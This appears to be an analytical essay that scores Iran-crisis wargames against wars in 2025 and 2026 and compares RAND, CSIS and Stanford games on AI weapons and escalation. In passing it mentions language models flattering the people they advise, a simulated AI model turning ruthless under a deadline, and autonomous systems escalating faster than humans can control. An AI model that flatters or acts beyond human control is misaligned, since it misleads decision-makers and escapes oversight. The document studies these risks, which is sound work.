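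The Iran team fired missiles at Israel and at Abqaiq, where Saudi Arabia processes oil for export. It asked Hizballah to shell Israeli cities and withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American team restrained Israel and kept asking Tehran for talks. The Iranian players took this for weakness and went further, firing on the Saudi city of Dhahran and mining the Strait of Hormuz. The American team then gave up on talks and prepared to reopen the strait by force. The Iran team never deliberately attacked American forces, although a minesweeper hit one of its mines.

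The players said they had little left to lose because Israel had already destroyed the only thing they cared about that it could destroy. They would have been more careful, they said, if the strike had left part of the nuclear programme standing. This explanation may be the most useful part of Pollack's account.

Pollack and his colleagues suspected that the real Iran would be more cautious than their players about attacking Saudi oil. That proved true in June 2025 but not in 2026. Pollack had also warned that Americans don't know how Iranian leaders make decisions, so nobody at the game could judge how accurate the Iran team was.

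Pollack (2012), in *A Series of Unfortunate Events*, reports a second game, played on 19 September 2012, this time about a crisis between the United States and Iran. In the scenario, Iranian agents trying to kill an American nuclear scientist had blown up a hotel in Aruba, killing 157 people. The American team responded with cyberattacks on forty Iranian facilities and fired several dozen cruise missiles at an isolated base of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime. It also sent a message that it did not want regime change. The American players considered this the minimum response.

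Iran had repeatedly threatened to close the strait if anyone attacked its territory, so the Iranian players felt they had to act there or look weak. They laid a small number of mines and sent speedboats to harass American warships. Two ships hit mines in quick succession, and the American team decided on a huge air and naval campaign. Its members had assumed Iran's threats were only rhetoric. Pollack recalls that another American team had made the same mistake about four years earlier, when a limited American strike led the Iran team to fire missiles at American bases in Kuwait and Qatar.

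The 2012 game ended as the simulated war began. By then, the Iran team had decided to respond to an American attack by striking U.S. forces and allies across the region and announcing that it would fight on "forever".

### Two games in 2019

In *Escalation or Negotiation?* (2019), CNAS describes an exercise it held on 21 May 2019 with seven teams, including separate ones for Europe, Russia and China. In the scenario, Iran had left the 2015 nuclear deal and was close to being able to build a bomb. The American and Iranian players both tried to look tough without starting a war, and both sought talks through Oman. The organisers thought the two sides would probably have returned to negotiations if left alone.

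The control team wanted to see what would cause a war, so it encouraged the Saudi and Emirati players to bomb Iranian oil facilities. Iran responded with sabotage against Saudi oil facilities, cyberattacks on the Emirates and mines in the strait, and the United States bombed Iranian ships and mine stores. The Saudi players said afterwards that they probably wouldn't have attacked without the encouragement. The path to war in this game therefore reflects the control team's choices more than Saudi Arabia's likely behaviour, though the Iranian players chose their own response.

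The Atlantic Council's game was published two months later. According to *Avenues for Conflict in the Gulf* (Watts, 2019), the organisers wanted to challenge a common belief in Washington that Iran would keep working through allied militias and avoid direct attacks. They used a matrix game, in which players argue why a move should succeed and a facilitator combines the arguments with a dice roll. The same teams played three sessions, and the Iran players did almost exactly what the belief implied, using militias and deniable tricks such as an "accidental" collision with a cruise ship, and taking care to avoid open war. The other teams also avoided direct confrontation, so the Iran players didn't have to decide how to respond to the bombing of Tehran.

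The table scores the main findings from these think-tank games against both wars.

| Finding | Game | June 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an Israeli strike, Iran spares American targets | Brookings 2009 | Hit | Untested |
| After an American strike, Iran fires at American bases in the Gulf | Brookings, about 2008 | Hit | Hit |
| After an attack on its territory, Iran disrupts the Strait of Hormuz | Brookings 2009 and 2012, CNAS 2019 | Miss | Hit |
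| Iran attacks its Gulf neighbours' oil industry | Brookings 2009, CNAS 2019 | Miss | Hit |
| Israel ends up in a large operation in Lebanon | Brookings 2009 | Miss | Hit |
| Iran leaves the NPT | Brookings 2009 and 2012 | Miss | Untested |
| Washington and Tehran both look for a way to avoid full war | CNAS 2019 | Hit | Miss |
| Iran relies on militias and avoids direct attacks | Atlantic Council 2019 | Miss | Miss |
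| Israel does little beyond its immediate borders | Atlantic Council 2019 | Miss | Miss |

Some of these scores are debatable. The 2026 war did not test the first finding because the United States attacked alongside Israel. Iran suspended cooperation with nuclear inspectors after June 2025 but stayed in the treaty, and its nuclear plans since the 2026 war remain unclear. CNAS correctly said that a dramatic step by one of the parties could bring full-scale war, but that finding is broad enough to fit almost any war.

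The row on Hormuz matters most. Expert Iran teams disrupted the strait in three separate games, after an Israeli strike, a limited American strike and a Saudi-Emirati strike. Green's work on role-playing suggests taking that agreement seriously. But when Israel and the United States both bombed Iran in June 2025, the strait stayed open. The players correctly foresaw that Iran would disrupt the strait, but expected it too early. The Middle East Forum, an advocacy think tank, attributes Iran's restraint in 2025 to Khamenei's judgment that closure was too risky, and argues that killing him removed the main obstacle to it. This is an interpretation of decisions made in private. If it is right, the published games left out an important factor, a change of leadership, because the same players ran Iran throughout each game.

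### Goldenberg's account of what the games had shown

Ilan Goldenberg led the Iran team in the Pentagon's policy office, later worked at CNAS and is now chief policy officer at J Street, a liberal pro-Israel lobby group. He says he has taken part in games on Iran, inside and outside government, for fifteen years. He set out the lessons of those games in *I Wargamed Iran for Obama. This Is the Worst-Case Scenario* (Goldenberg, 2026), published on 18 March, almost three weeks into the war.

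In most of those games, he writes, Iran held back while the conflict was small because it feared a full war with the United States. Once the Americans had entered directly and the regime thought it might fall, Iran would strike American bases, harass shipping, call on its allied militias, and attack oil facilities and civilian targets, hoping the damage would make other countries press Washington to stop.

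Goldenberg's pattern matches the war of 2026 very well, but he described it after the war had started, so it can't count as a successful prediction by itself. Earlier work supports part of it. Goldenberg, Schwed and Thomas wrote in 2019 that Iran would probably close the strait only if it felt that the regime was under threat, but their study, *In Dire Straits?*, relied on scenarios, interviews and expert judgement, with no players. In the published games, Iran teams mined the strait over much less, so the games were less consistent than his pattern suggests. Many of the games he has in mind were official, so the missing evidence may be in Pentagon files.

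Goldenberg also lists the difficulty of reopening the strait among the lessons, but the 2019 study gives him less support here. In its worst scenario, which he and his co-authors rated "relatively unlikely", the United States destroyed Iran's navy in two to four weeks and tankers moved again after four to ten weeks. The fighting and the disruption have both lasted far longer. The study did better on prices. In it, oil started at $65 a barrel and still cost $80 to $100 a year later, a rise of roughly 23% to 54%. Nine months into the war, oil cost well over 30% more than before it.

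In posts collected in bne IntelliNews' *Quagmire in the Gulf* (2026), Goldenberg also acknowledged that the games had wrongly assumed a closed strait would be closed to everyone. Iran was still moving its own oil through while disrupting everyone else's. Ewers and Tabatabai write that analysts had expected Iran to close the strait only as a last resort, because it would lose its own exports and anger China. Iran instead let selected ships through and charged some of them tolls in Chinese currency, so it could keep the pressure on for much longer than the games implied.

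### What Washington knew and what it used

In mid-March a reporter asked Donald Trump whether he was surprised that nobody had briefed him that Iran might respond by attacking Gulf countries. Goldenberg quotes his reply, "Nobody. Nobody. No no no," and concludes that either Trump was lying or his administration had cut itself off from people who knew better.

Trump's short reply to a reporter can't establish what his briefers told him. Ewers and Tabatabai think he had a point, since no one expected attacks of such speed and intensity. American analysts had assumed that Iran would attack only some Gulf states and spare those it saw as uninvolved, especially Oman. Iran hit Oman on the first day, a day after the Omani foreign minister had announced a breakthrough in the talks. The experts didn't foresee this, so they could not have warned Washington.

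Experts did foresee the general danger. Sixteen years before the war, Brookings published a game in which Iran fired missiles at Saudi Arabia and mined the strait. Pollack warned in 2012 that Iran might well carry out its threats. Ewers and Tabatabai say that planning for a conflict with Iran always included closure of the strait, yet they count the failure to prepare for it among the administration's avoidable mistakes, along with the slow evacuation of Americans. They also say that analysts correctly expected the regime to survive the killing of its leaders. On these points the government did not use the experts' work, as with the Sigma games on Vietnam.

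Why it did not is less clear. Ewers and Tabatabai blame cuts to the federal workforce and disdain for expert analysis, among other things. They also suggest that the administration may have expected a repeat of June 2025, or of Iran's muted response to the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani in 2020. This second explanation is easier to sympathise with, because the president had recent evidence that Iran backed down. In June 2025 Iran did much less than most of the Iran teams had done in the published games.

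The error was to treat the 2025 and 2026 wars as alike. In 2025 the United States bombed a few nuclear sites and stopped, but in 2026 it helped kill the supreme leader and called for the end of the regime. The Brookings players who said in 2009 that they had nothing left to lose had already explained why this difference might matter. An official who read only the headline result, that Iran mined the strait, would have missed their explanation, and briefing slides rarely have room for players' reasons.

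### AI in the war

Much less is certain about what AI did. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, argues that the technology was useful for running the campaign but bad at planning it. His evidence is a remark he overheard from a diplomat whose country was not a main party to the war, and he only presumes that the Americans used AI for strategy. He gives plausible reasons why a language model might give poor strategic advice, such as its tendency to flatter the person asking, but they don't show that one did so in this war.

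The pace of the war is at most weak evidence that AI played a role. Just Security reports more than a thousand strike sorties in the first 24 hours. Software that finds and ranks targets could make that pace easier to reach, but so could target lists that planners had built over many years.

The most serious documented error is the bombing of an elementary school, which killed 170 people, most of them children. Ewers and Tabatabai call it a controllable mistake and do not attribute it to AI. To establish that AI contributed, investigators would need to know which system, if any, proposed the building as a target, how old its data were, who approved the strike, and how much time they had to check it.

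None of the Iran games was about AI. The players in 2012 and 2019 used cyberattacks, but people chose the targets and gave the advice. If targeting records eventually show that AI set the pace of the opening strikes or helped put the school on a target list, all of these games left out something important. For now, the games are evidence about how well experts foresee what governments will do, but provide no evidence either way about AI.

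### The war in December 2026

The war has lasted longer than the conflict in any game about it. The 2009 Brookings game ended eight days after the first strike, and the 2012 Brookings game and the CNAS game ended when the fighting had barely begun. None of the players had to work out how to end the war, so the long struggle over a settlement is the largest omission in the published games.

On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that halted military operations, lifted the blockade and reopened the strait, at least temporarily. Within five days Iran announced that it had closed the strait again, according to *US-Iran talks go into Day 2 after Trump threats, Hormuz closure* (Pamuk, Graham and Ramadan, 2026), a report from the peace talks in Switzerland. In early July Iran attacked ships that did not use its approved route, the United States bombed Iran in response,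 and on 10 July Trump declared the ceasefire over. On 1 August he held off on a new round of strikes and turned to sanctions and the renewed blockade. Limited exchanges of fire resumed in September.

The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that by early December the talks had been stuck for months, although Qatar was still trying to revive them. On 4 December Iran's top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, said the strait would stay closed until the United States had met all seven of Iran's conditions. Iran has not published the full list. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Pezeshkian wants a "peaceful solution"* (2026), an Arabic newspaper report, says, based on officials' remarks, that the conditions include an end to the war on all fronts, the lifting of sanctions and the blockade, compensation, and guarantees against further attacks.

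Trump said he no longer needs a deal because the blockade is working. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported the same day that American forces had turned back 163 vessels. The White House maintains that the shipping lanes are safe and open, but the data firm Kpler counted attacks on at least 19 vessels in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November. Trump also said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it has a new government.

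## Two games on AI and deterrence that reached different results

None of the Iran games centred on AI, but two American research institutes have run games that did. RAND, which does much of its work for the US government, published one in 2020 in which fast autonomous weapons made a conflict more severe than the players intended. In 2023 the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave two groups of experts different information about an imaginary rival's AI and found that this made little difference to how they handled a crisis. Both institutes were studying deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by convincing the attacker that it would lose more than it gained. At first, the two results seem to contradict each other.

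### RAND's game

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, draws on a wargame they set in a future in which China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and everyone has AI and autonomous systems. In *The Serious Side of Gaming*, a RAND interview from the same year, Wong gives the question behind the game: "If you make decisions at machine speeds, can things escalate at machine speeds?"

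Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human guidance. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, which then acted within those limits. Each side had to understand both people and machines. A Chinese commander, for example, had to predict what a Japanese machine would do, and the machine had to interpret what the commander did. Wong and her colleagues think machines will probably be worse than people at reading signals, especially signals that someone wants to de-escalate.

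The players also changed how autonomous their systems were during the conflict to show resolve and commitment. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a similar scenario imagined by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, in which President Kennedy programs his ships during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to fire on any Soviet vessel that tries to cross the blockade line. If Moscow had believed this, the threat would have been very convincing, because Kennedy could no longer back down. But he would also have been trusting a machine not to misidentify an ambiguous ship.

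Before the game, the organisers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other while nobody cared. Instead, the fighting eventually killed people, and Wong says it was "a different game after that". According to her, the machines escalated in ways the humans hadn't expected and couldn't manage. The report attributes inadvertent escalation in the game to the speed of the autonomous systems. It also suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although allies may not see a switch to uncrewed forces as a weaker promise to defend them.

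Wong and her colleagues call the report exploratory and recommend playing more scenarios. They had no comparison group, so they can't show that the same players would have kept control if the weapons had been slower. The finding about speed also depends partly on the organisers' guesses about how such machines would behave, as it would in any game where adjudicators have to make such guesses. The finding about autonomy settings is more reliable, because the players chose the settings themselves.

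It is also doubtful that governments would give machines this much freedom. According to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, if China blockaded Taiwan, senior American policymakers would probably restrict autonomous weapons to jobs such as gathering intelligence or laying smart mines, because of the risk of escalation. Keating, a journalist at Vox, played in a Hoover Institution game in autumn 2025 in which every group insisted on a human order before its AI system could fire, however dangerous the crisis became. RAND's result is best read as showing that if both sides let machines act, speed may take the conflict out of human control.

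### The "flash war" hypothesis

RAND's result is an example of what Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at CNAS, calls a "flash war". He takes the idea from the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 9% within minutes and recovered in less than an hour. Trading programs had reacted to each other's sales faster than people could step in. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre warned that wars could spiral in the same way.

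A flash war can happen only if both sides have systems that can act without human approval each time. One system reacts to something ambiguous, such as a drone that comes too close. A system on the other side treats that reaction as an attack and responds, and the first system responds in turn. By the time a commander understands what is happening, both sides have lost ships. No authority can stop the fighting the way a stock exchange can halt trading when prices fall too fast.

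In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird, who contributed to the RAND report, describes several ways autonomous weapons could worsen a crisis between the United States and Russia. Only some depend on machines reacting to each other. A government that expects to lose quickly may strike first, before any machine has fired. Once fighting begins, it may move too fast for leaders to exchange messages or consider a way out. A weapon programmed to exploit every opening might also attack during a lull that the enemy intended as a sign of restraint.

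Laird's remaining concern, which has little to do with speed, is that Russia could misread an attack by autonomous weapons. He imagines NATO using swarms of them around 2030 to destroy Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad while trying to expel a Russian invasion force from the Baltics. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so Moscow might think NATO was preparing to disarm it, and might use its nuclear weapons while it still could. Ordinary missiles could cause the same fear, but Laird thinks autonomous weapons would make it stronger.

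Shorter warning times can also cause trouble while humans are still giving the orders. Stephen Herzog of the Middlebury Institute gave Keating an example in which an American long-range conventional missile fails to launch at a Chinese target. An AI battle-management system then proposes using a submarine just off the Chinese coast. This makes military sense, but China might have seconds instead of minutes to work out whether it was under nuclear attack.

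Horowitz sets out the opposing case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Armed forces want weapons that work, and they test them. Leaders in a crisis want to keep their options open, so they have good reason not to hand over decisions that could start a nuclear war. He doesn't dismiss the danger, though. He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first and too little in some later periods, and he says that nobody yet has the evidence to measure the effect on stability. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green had already argued that autonomous systems might speed up a conventional war but might also give leaders more time, for instance by making military communications harder to disrupt.

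Much of the disagreement is about which decisions governments would delegate to AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, but lists machine speed as one way AI makes people more likely to launch them. A flash war requires only that both sides delegate the defence of a ship, not a nuclear launch.

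### The CSIS games

CSIS researchers Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias ran two tabletop exercises in 2023 to test claims about AI and escalation. Their report, *Algorithmic Stability*, criticizes earlier arguments for relying on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and games that were not designed as tests. The exercises involved 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience.

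The players advised Green State, a nuclear power bound by treaty to defend a small country, Orange State. Purple State, also a nuclear power, had a maritime dispute with Orange. The researchers invented the countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of China or Russia. They did not tell the players that the games were 1.5-sided. Purple followed a script and became more aggressive in every round, so nothing Green did could deter it.

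The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups and put them in separate rooms, each with a facilitator. Both groups received the same briefing on the crisis, the military balance and Green's goals, but different intelligence estimates of Purple's AI. One group learned how advanced Purple's AI was compared with Green's, while the other knew that Purple had military AI but not how capable it was or how Purple used it.

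In round one, Purple and Orange were in a crisis but not yet fighting. Each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, split evenly among diplomatic, informational, military and economic options and graded from mild to severe.

In round two, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Twenty missiles got through, killing as many as 20 of Orange's troops and four Green advisers. Players now chose a military response and which part of Purple's "battle network" to hit: its sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or weapons. In round three, Purple launched large-scale attacks on Orange and Green, hitting Green's satellites, early-warning radars, bomber bases and submarine ports, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. After each military choice, players rated the risk of nuclear escalation from 1 to 6.

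Most comparisons between the groups showed no statistically significant difference. In round one, the groups chose similar kinds of response, with similar average severity. In the later rounds, neither their choices of target nor their ratings of nuclear risk differed significantly. Players in both groups preferred to combine diplomacy, intelligence, economic pressure and military moves, and nobody relied on military options alone. The researchers conclude that AI will add to strategy without fundamentally changing it, and that their result contradicts the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

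The players' discussions varied more than the statistics did. Players who knew about Purple's AI talked mainly about Purple's leaders and how to reach them through diplomats. They wanted more surveillance of the region but worried that Purple's automated warning systems might mistake it for preparation to attack. They reassured themselves that software trained on past events would rarely predict war, because wars are rare. That may be true of software that forecasts wars, but a ship's defensive system reacts to whatever is approaching the ship.

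Players who didn't know about Purple's AI made more diplomatic approaches and wanted both countries to understand each other's systems. They also wanted more surveillance, partly to find out whether Purple was using AI that might misread them. Some feared that Purple would respond by moving forces forward. The group decided to accept that risk but also suggested moving Green's ships and aircraft away from Purple to show that it wanted to calm the crisis.

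The group that knew about Purple's AI also chose the mildest kind of response more often, ten times compared with four in the other group, because they expected Purple's systems to notice a weak signal. The other group preferred medium-strength moves that would probe Purple's abilities and resolve. These made up 60% of its choices, compared with 36% of the informed group's.

In round two, players who knew about Purple's AI discussed attacking its decision-making systems to slow the crisis down. They were reluctant to hit large data centres, which often share sites with civilian power and telecommunications. The uninformed group preferred to attack Purple's weapons, which seemed safest because they didn't know how Purple made its decisions. Some of them also worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its software giving worse advice based on old information.

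The two groups did differ significantly in round three. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out. Those who didn't know chose a more aggressive conventional attack, arguing that hitting hard was the best way to end the fighting. CSIS concludes that ignorance of a rival's algorithms makes escalation more likely, but only once fighting has begun.

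### What 29 players can show

A finding of no significant difference means that the data could not rule out chance, not that the groups behaved alike. How informative the finding is depends on the study's power, its probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no real difference.

With 29 players, there were about 15 in each group. If 30% of the informed players chose a forceful response, about 79% of the uninformed players would have had to do the same for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the standard formula for comparing two percentages. The formula slightly overstates this chance for groups this small. With Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, the chance of detecting the same difference falls to roughly two in three.

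If ignorance of the rival's AI raised the share of experts who chose force from 30% to 50%, that would matter a great deal to a president. With 15 players in each group, the standard formula gives about a one in five chance of detecting such a difference. The researchers would have needed about 93 players in each group for an 80% chance.

The researchers also compared ratings and levels of severity, and six-point scales carry more information than yes-or-no answers. Even so, they could only have detected a gap between the group averages of about one standard deviation or more, which is very large for an experiment that changed one item in a briefing. In round one, each player also made three choices. The published percentages imply about 39 choices in one group and 38 in the other, or about 13 players each, so a few players may be missing from that comparison. If every choice were independent,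 the researchers could have detected a difference between 30% and 61%.

The choices were not independent, however. Each player made three of them, and players in a group shared a room, a facilitator and a conversation, so one persuasive player, such as a retired general, could sway several others. Even if everybody chose before talking in round one, they had heard each other's views by round two.

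Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of players by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of people in a room and r measures how alike their answers are, from 0 to 1. If there were seven to a room and r was 0.2, which is a guess, the divisor is 2.2, and 15 players provide about as much information as seven independent ones. With the equivalent of seven independent players a side, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference, something like 30% against 95%. There were also at most a handful of rooms, so it is hard to separate the effect of the briefing from the effect of who was in which room.

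The same problems weaken the findings that suggest AI is dangerous. The gap in medium-strength responses, 36% against 60%, is close to the usual threshold for significance if every choice is independent, and well short of it if they aren't. The round-three difference was the only significant result among about six comparisons. If none of the six differences were real and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance of at least one significant result. The groups had also spent two rounds apart by then, so each had time to develop its own habits. The difference may be real, and the players gave a sensible reason for it, but it needs to be tested in another experiment.

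League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, call a wargame "analytic" only if it controls variables, tests specific hypotheses and is run enough times to show whether a result is significant. The CSIS games meet the first two conditions but not the third. Schneider's game on cyber weaknesses in nuclear command, with about 115 teams, came much closer to meeting the third.

CSIS admits some of these limits. The researchers say that they had few observations, that differences in age, gender or experience could have affected the results, and that they would like more players from outside the United States. They also want to add groups facing a rival with no AI, or with better AI. Both groups in the game faced a rival that had AI, so the researchers could not measure its effect on a crisis. Their claim that different levels of AI had no observable effect is too broad, because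 they varied only what players knew about Purple's AI.

### Why both results can stand

| | RAND, 2020 | CSIS, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | China against the United States, Japan and South Korea | Invented nuclear rivals and a small ally |
| What AI did in play | Autonomous systems acted within settings that players chose | Nothing directly: players only read about the rival's AI |
| Comparison | None | Rival's AI known or unknown |
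| Main result | Machine speed led to inadvertent escalation | Little difference until large-scale fighting began |
| Main weakness | One exploratory game, and somebody had to decide how the machines behaved | Too few players to detect anything but huge differences |

The RAND organisers let machines act, whereas the CSIS researchers told players about a rival's machines. A flash war could not have happened in the CSIS games, because people chose all of Green's moves and the researchers had scripted all of Purple's. Purple would have fired the same missiles however well its software worked. *Algorithmic Stability* opens by asking what the Cuban missile crisis would look like at machine speed, but the CSIS games could not test that.

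RAND's game, however, provides no evidence about whether experts become reckless when they learn that an opponent uses AI. Perhaps they don't, and officials would handle the start of a real crisis as carefully as the CSIS players did, with diplomats and surveillance aircraft, but lose control a few days later when two uncrewed ships met. Experts' caution in the early rounds is reassuring only if those experts are still making the decisions later.

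Both games suggest that it matters what each side knows about the other's machines. The RAND players increased autonomy as a signal, which works only if the other side notices. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, but such threats also depend on the rival knowing about the AI. Secret automation risks an accident without deterring anyone. If the CSIS result from round three is right, an opponent that is unsure about the machines also hits harder.

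Experts in another game also favoured openness. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS, and Schneider ran a tabletop exercise set about six years in the future, in which an American carrier group supported the Philippines against China and both powers had large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, ships and small submarines. Existing collision-avoidance rules fit uncrewed vessels badly, since some require a constant lookout. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt public safety rules for uncrewed systems even if China refused or cheated. Shugart argues that Washington would give up little, because it would probably program its vessels to follow such rules anyway. The participants' conclusion is expert advice and doesn't show that the rules would prevent a clash.

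### Scoring the findings

The best real conflict to compare with these games is the short one between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Keating thinks it was probably the first between nuclear-armed rivals in which both sides used AI-assisted weapons and AI-generated misinformation. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir in April, India suspended a treaty on shared rivers, closed the main land crossing and expelled Pakistani military advisers. India launched missiles about two weeks later, and the fighting lasted four days before a ceasefire.

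This fits the CSIS finding that officials combine several kinds of pressure, but nearly all governments do that, so it was an easy prediction. The conflict doesn't test RAND's finding about speed, because India's leaders had two weeks to think before they ordered strikes, and published accounts don't show one side's weapons setting off the other's without human decisions in between. Keating reports that false information on social media pushed both sides towards more aggressive positions. The RAND and CSIS findings both omit this effect.

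The Iran war is a poorer test of RAND's finding, which concerns what happens when both sides have AI systems. According to Keating, American officials told reporters that the military used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the Maven targeting system widely in the bombing campaign, but the United States was fighting a much weaker opponent. In 2023, Russian pilots forced an American drone to crash into the Black Sea, and Washington protested but did not retaliate by force. This gives slight support to Wong's observation that deaths, rather than lost machines, escalate a crisis. It doesn't show what would happen when people start dying in a conflict that began with robots.

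| Finding | Game | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The speed of autonomous systems causes inadvertent escalation | RAND | Untested |
| Commanders change autonomy settings to show resolve | RAND | Untested |
| Human deaths sharply worsen a conflict between machines | RAND | Untested |
| Officials respond to a crisis with a mix of instruments | CSIS | Hit, though an easy one |
| Not knowing a rival's AI makes no difference early in a crisis | CSIS | Untested |
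| Not knowing a rival's AI leads to harder strikes once fighting is under way | CSIS | Untested |

Commentators have become more worried during 2026. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that existing AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports that in Kenneth Payne's simulated nuclear crises between AI models, one model was passive until it faced a deadline and then became ruthless. These are reasons to take time pressure seriously, but neither is based on observing real forces.

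Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes further and claims that a crisis of this kind has already happened between the two countries. Even a confirmed near miss would support RAND's finding only if machines on one or both sides had acted faster than people could control them. If one side's commanders took their time and still believed bad information from an AI system, the cause would be misplaced trust in the software. Investigators would need a timeline showing what each system did, when a person first knew about it, and whether that person could still have stopped it.

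## The Stanford game on an AI weapon in the Taiwan Strait

RAND's game had no comparison group, and CSIS's had too few players and no AI that acted during play. A Stanford University game, described in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), avoids most of these problems. The researchers asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, what to do in a fictional crisis with China in which an American AI weapon accidentally kills people. They randomly varied how reliable the weapon was, how well its crew knew it, and how China behaved after the accident. They also gave the game to language models, and used the experts' responses mainly to judge the models' responses.

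### The crisis and the weapon

The players came from universities, intelligence agencies, the armed forces and government. Each team acted as the committee of deputies that advises the American president in a crisis, with roles such as the deputy secretary of defence and the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific. They planned for the next seven days and could use diplomacy, sanctions and cyberattacks as well as force.

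The scenario is set in 2026. In April China sends an unusually large group of bombers into the zone that Taiwan monitors for air defence. In May the United States promises Taiwan advanced missiles, which would need up to 1,000 American advisers and trainers on the island. In June China rehearses an invasion, and the United States sends an aircraft carrier and its escorts.

Chinese maritime militia vessels, civilian boats that work for the armed forces, then crowd the American ships. One destroyer develops a fault and tries to leave for port. The militia fire light weapons at a helicopter bringing the destroyer extra security staff but hit nothing, and the American commander decides not to fire back. His crews are overworked, and their existing defences can't keep up with so many boats and aircraft.

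The commander has a new AI system that links the defences of all his ships, distinguishes friend from foe and decides which targets to shoot first. It can fire by itself, which makes the ships 25–30% more effective in combat, or leave the final decision to a person. Nobody has used it in a crisis before, and only the president can authorise it. He gives the team three priorities, in order: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis. Since avoiding escalation comes last, a player who follows the list strictly has some reason to switch the system on.

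In the first move, teams chose from seven orders and could combine them. Four concerned when to shoot, from firing at nearby Chinese vessels to holding fire at all costs. The other three had the AI pick the target and fire, the AI pick the target and a person fire, or a person do both.

Some teams read that the system had judged threats correctly 95–99% of the time in tests, and others that it had done so 70–85% of the time. At those rates, if it judged 300 approaching boats and aircraft, the better version would get 3 to 15 wrong and the worse one 45 to 90. The researchers also varied whether the crew had trained mostly on computers or had practised under stress in highly realistic conditions.

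### The accident

In the second move, the president has decided to use the weapon, regardless of what the team advised. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer connected to the AI system opens fire on militia boats and causes heavy Chinese casualties. Chinese social media users call the dead fishermen heroes and demand that their government punish the United States. America's allies say nothing and wait to see what Washington does.

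The game has two versions of what happens next. In one, China exploits the accident. American intelligence reports a secret speech in which Xi Jinping said the time was ripe to take Taiwan, and Beijing claims the seas around the island as its internal waters and starts regulating all flights. In the other, China wants to keep things as they are. It condemns the killings, announces military exercises and calls for calm, while American intelligence sees no new deployments and the militia boats withdraw. The briefing for this version is a little muddled, because it also has Chinese vessels still operating close to the carrier group.

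Teams then chose their response from a longer list that included attacking, defending, diplomacy, economic punishment or incentives, special operations, cyberattacks, gathering intelligence and calling up reserves.

### What the experts chose

China's posture changed what the experts did, but neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a statistically significant effect. Lamparth and colleagues summarise these tests only as "effect" or "no effect", without the size or direction. Their summary therefore doesn't rule out that the teams were tougher on the China that called for calm, though that would be very odd.

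The paper describes individual choices mainly by comparing the experts with the language models. In the first move, the experts were less likely than any of the models to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon, and less likely than the two newer models to let the AI pick targets for a person to shoot. This doesn't show that the experts were keener to fight, since they could have given the stricter order to wait for the president's approval. The militia had also already shot at the helicopter, so "unless fired upon" gave the ships more freedom than the phrase suggests.

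Teams that made aggressive choices in the first move had a 94% probability of doing so again in the second, compared with 65% for teams that had made de-escalatory choices. But the researchers define aggression very broadly. In the second move, only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory, while gathering intelligence and acting to deter China both count as aggressive. In the first move, even having a person choose the target and fire counts as aggressive. Lamparth and colleagues call the classification subjective and use it only to compare groups. So the 65% doesn't mean that most of the cautious teams wanted to fight after the accident.

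If these results carry over to a real accident, officials in Washington would pay close attention to Beijing's next move and much less to how the weapon had performed in tests. Those who had wanted a firm line beforehand would mostly still want one. Before the accident, test results would have little influence on the officials deciding how freely the weapon may fire, which is worrying if it tested badly. Experts may not trust test scores for a system that has never faced a real enemy, or they may have settled views about machines and weapons that scores won't change. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

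### Limits of the experiment

The "no effect" results may be due to the small number of teams. Players within a team decide together, so the useful sample is 48 teams, or about 24 on each side of a comparison if the split was even. If 30% of the teams with the less accurate weapon chose a particular order, about 70% of the teams with the more accurate one would have had to choose it for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would have detected a rise from 30% to 50% only about three times in ten. The game was better able to detect differences than the CSIS one, but its results still can't rule out a large effect of accuracy.

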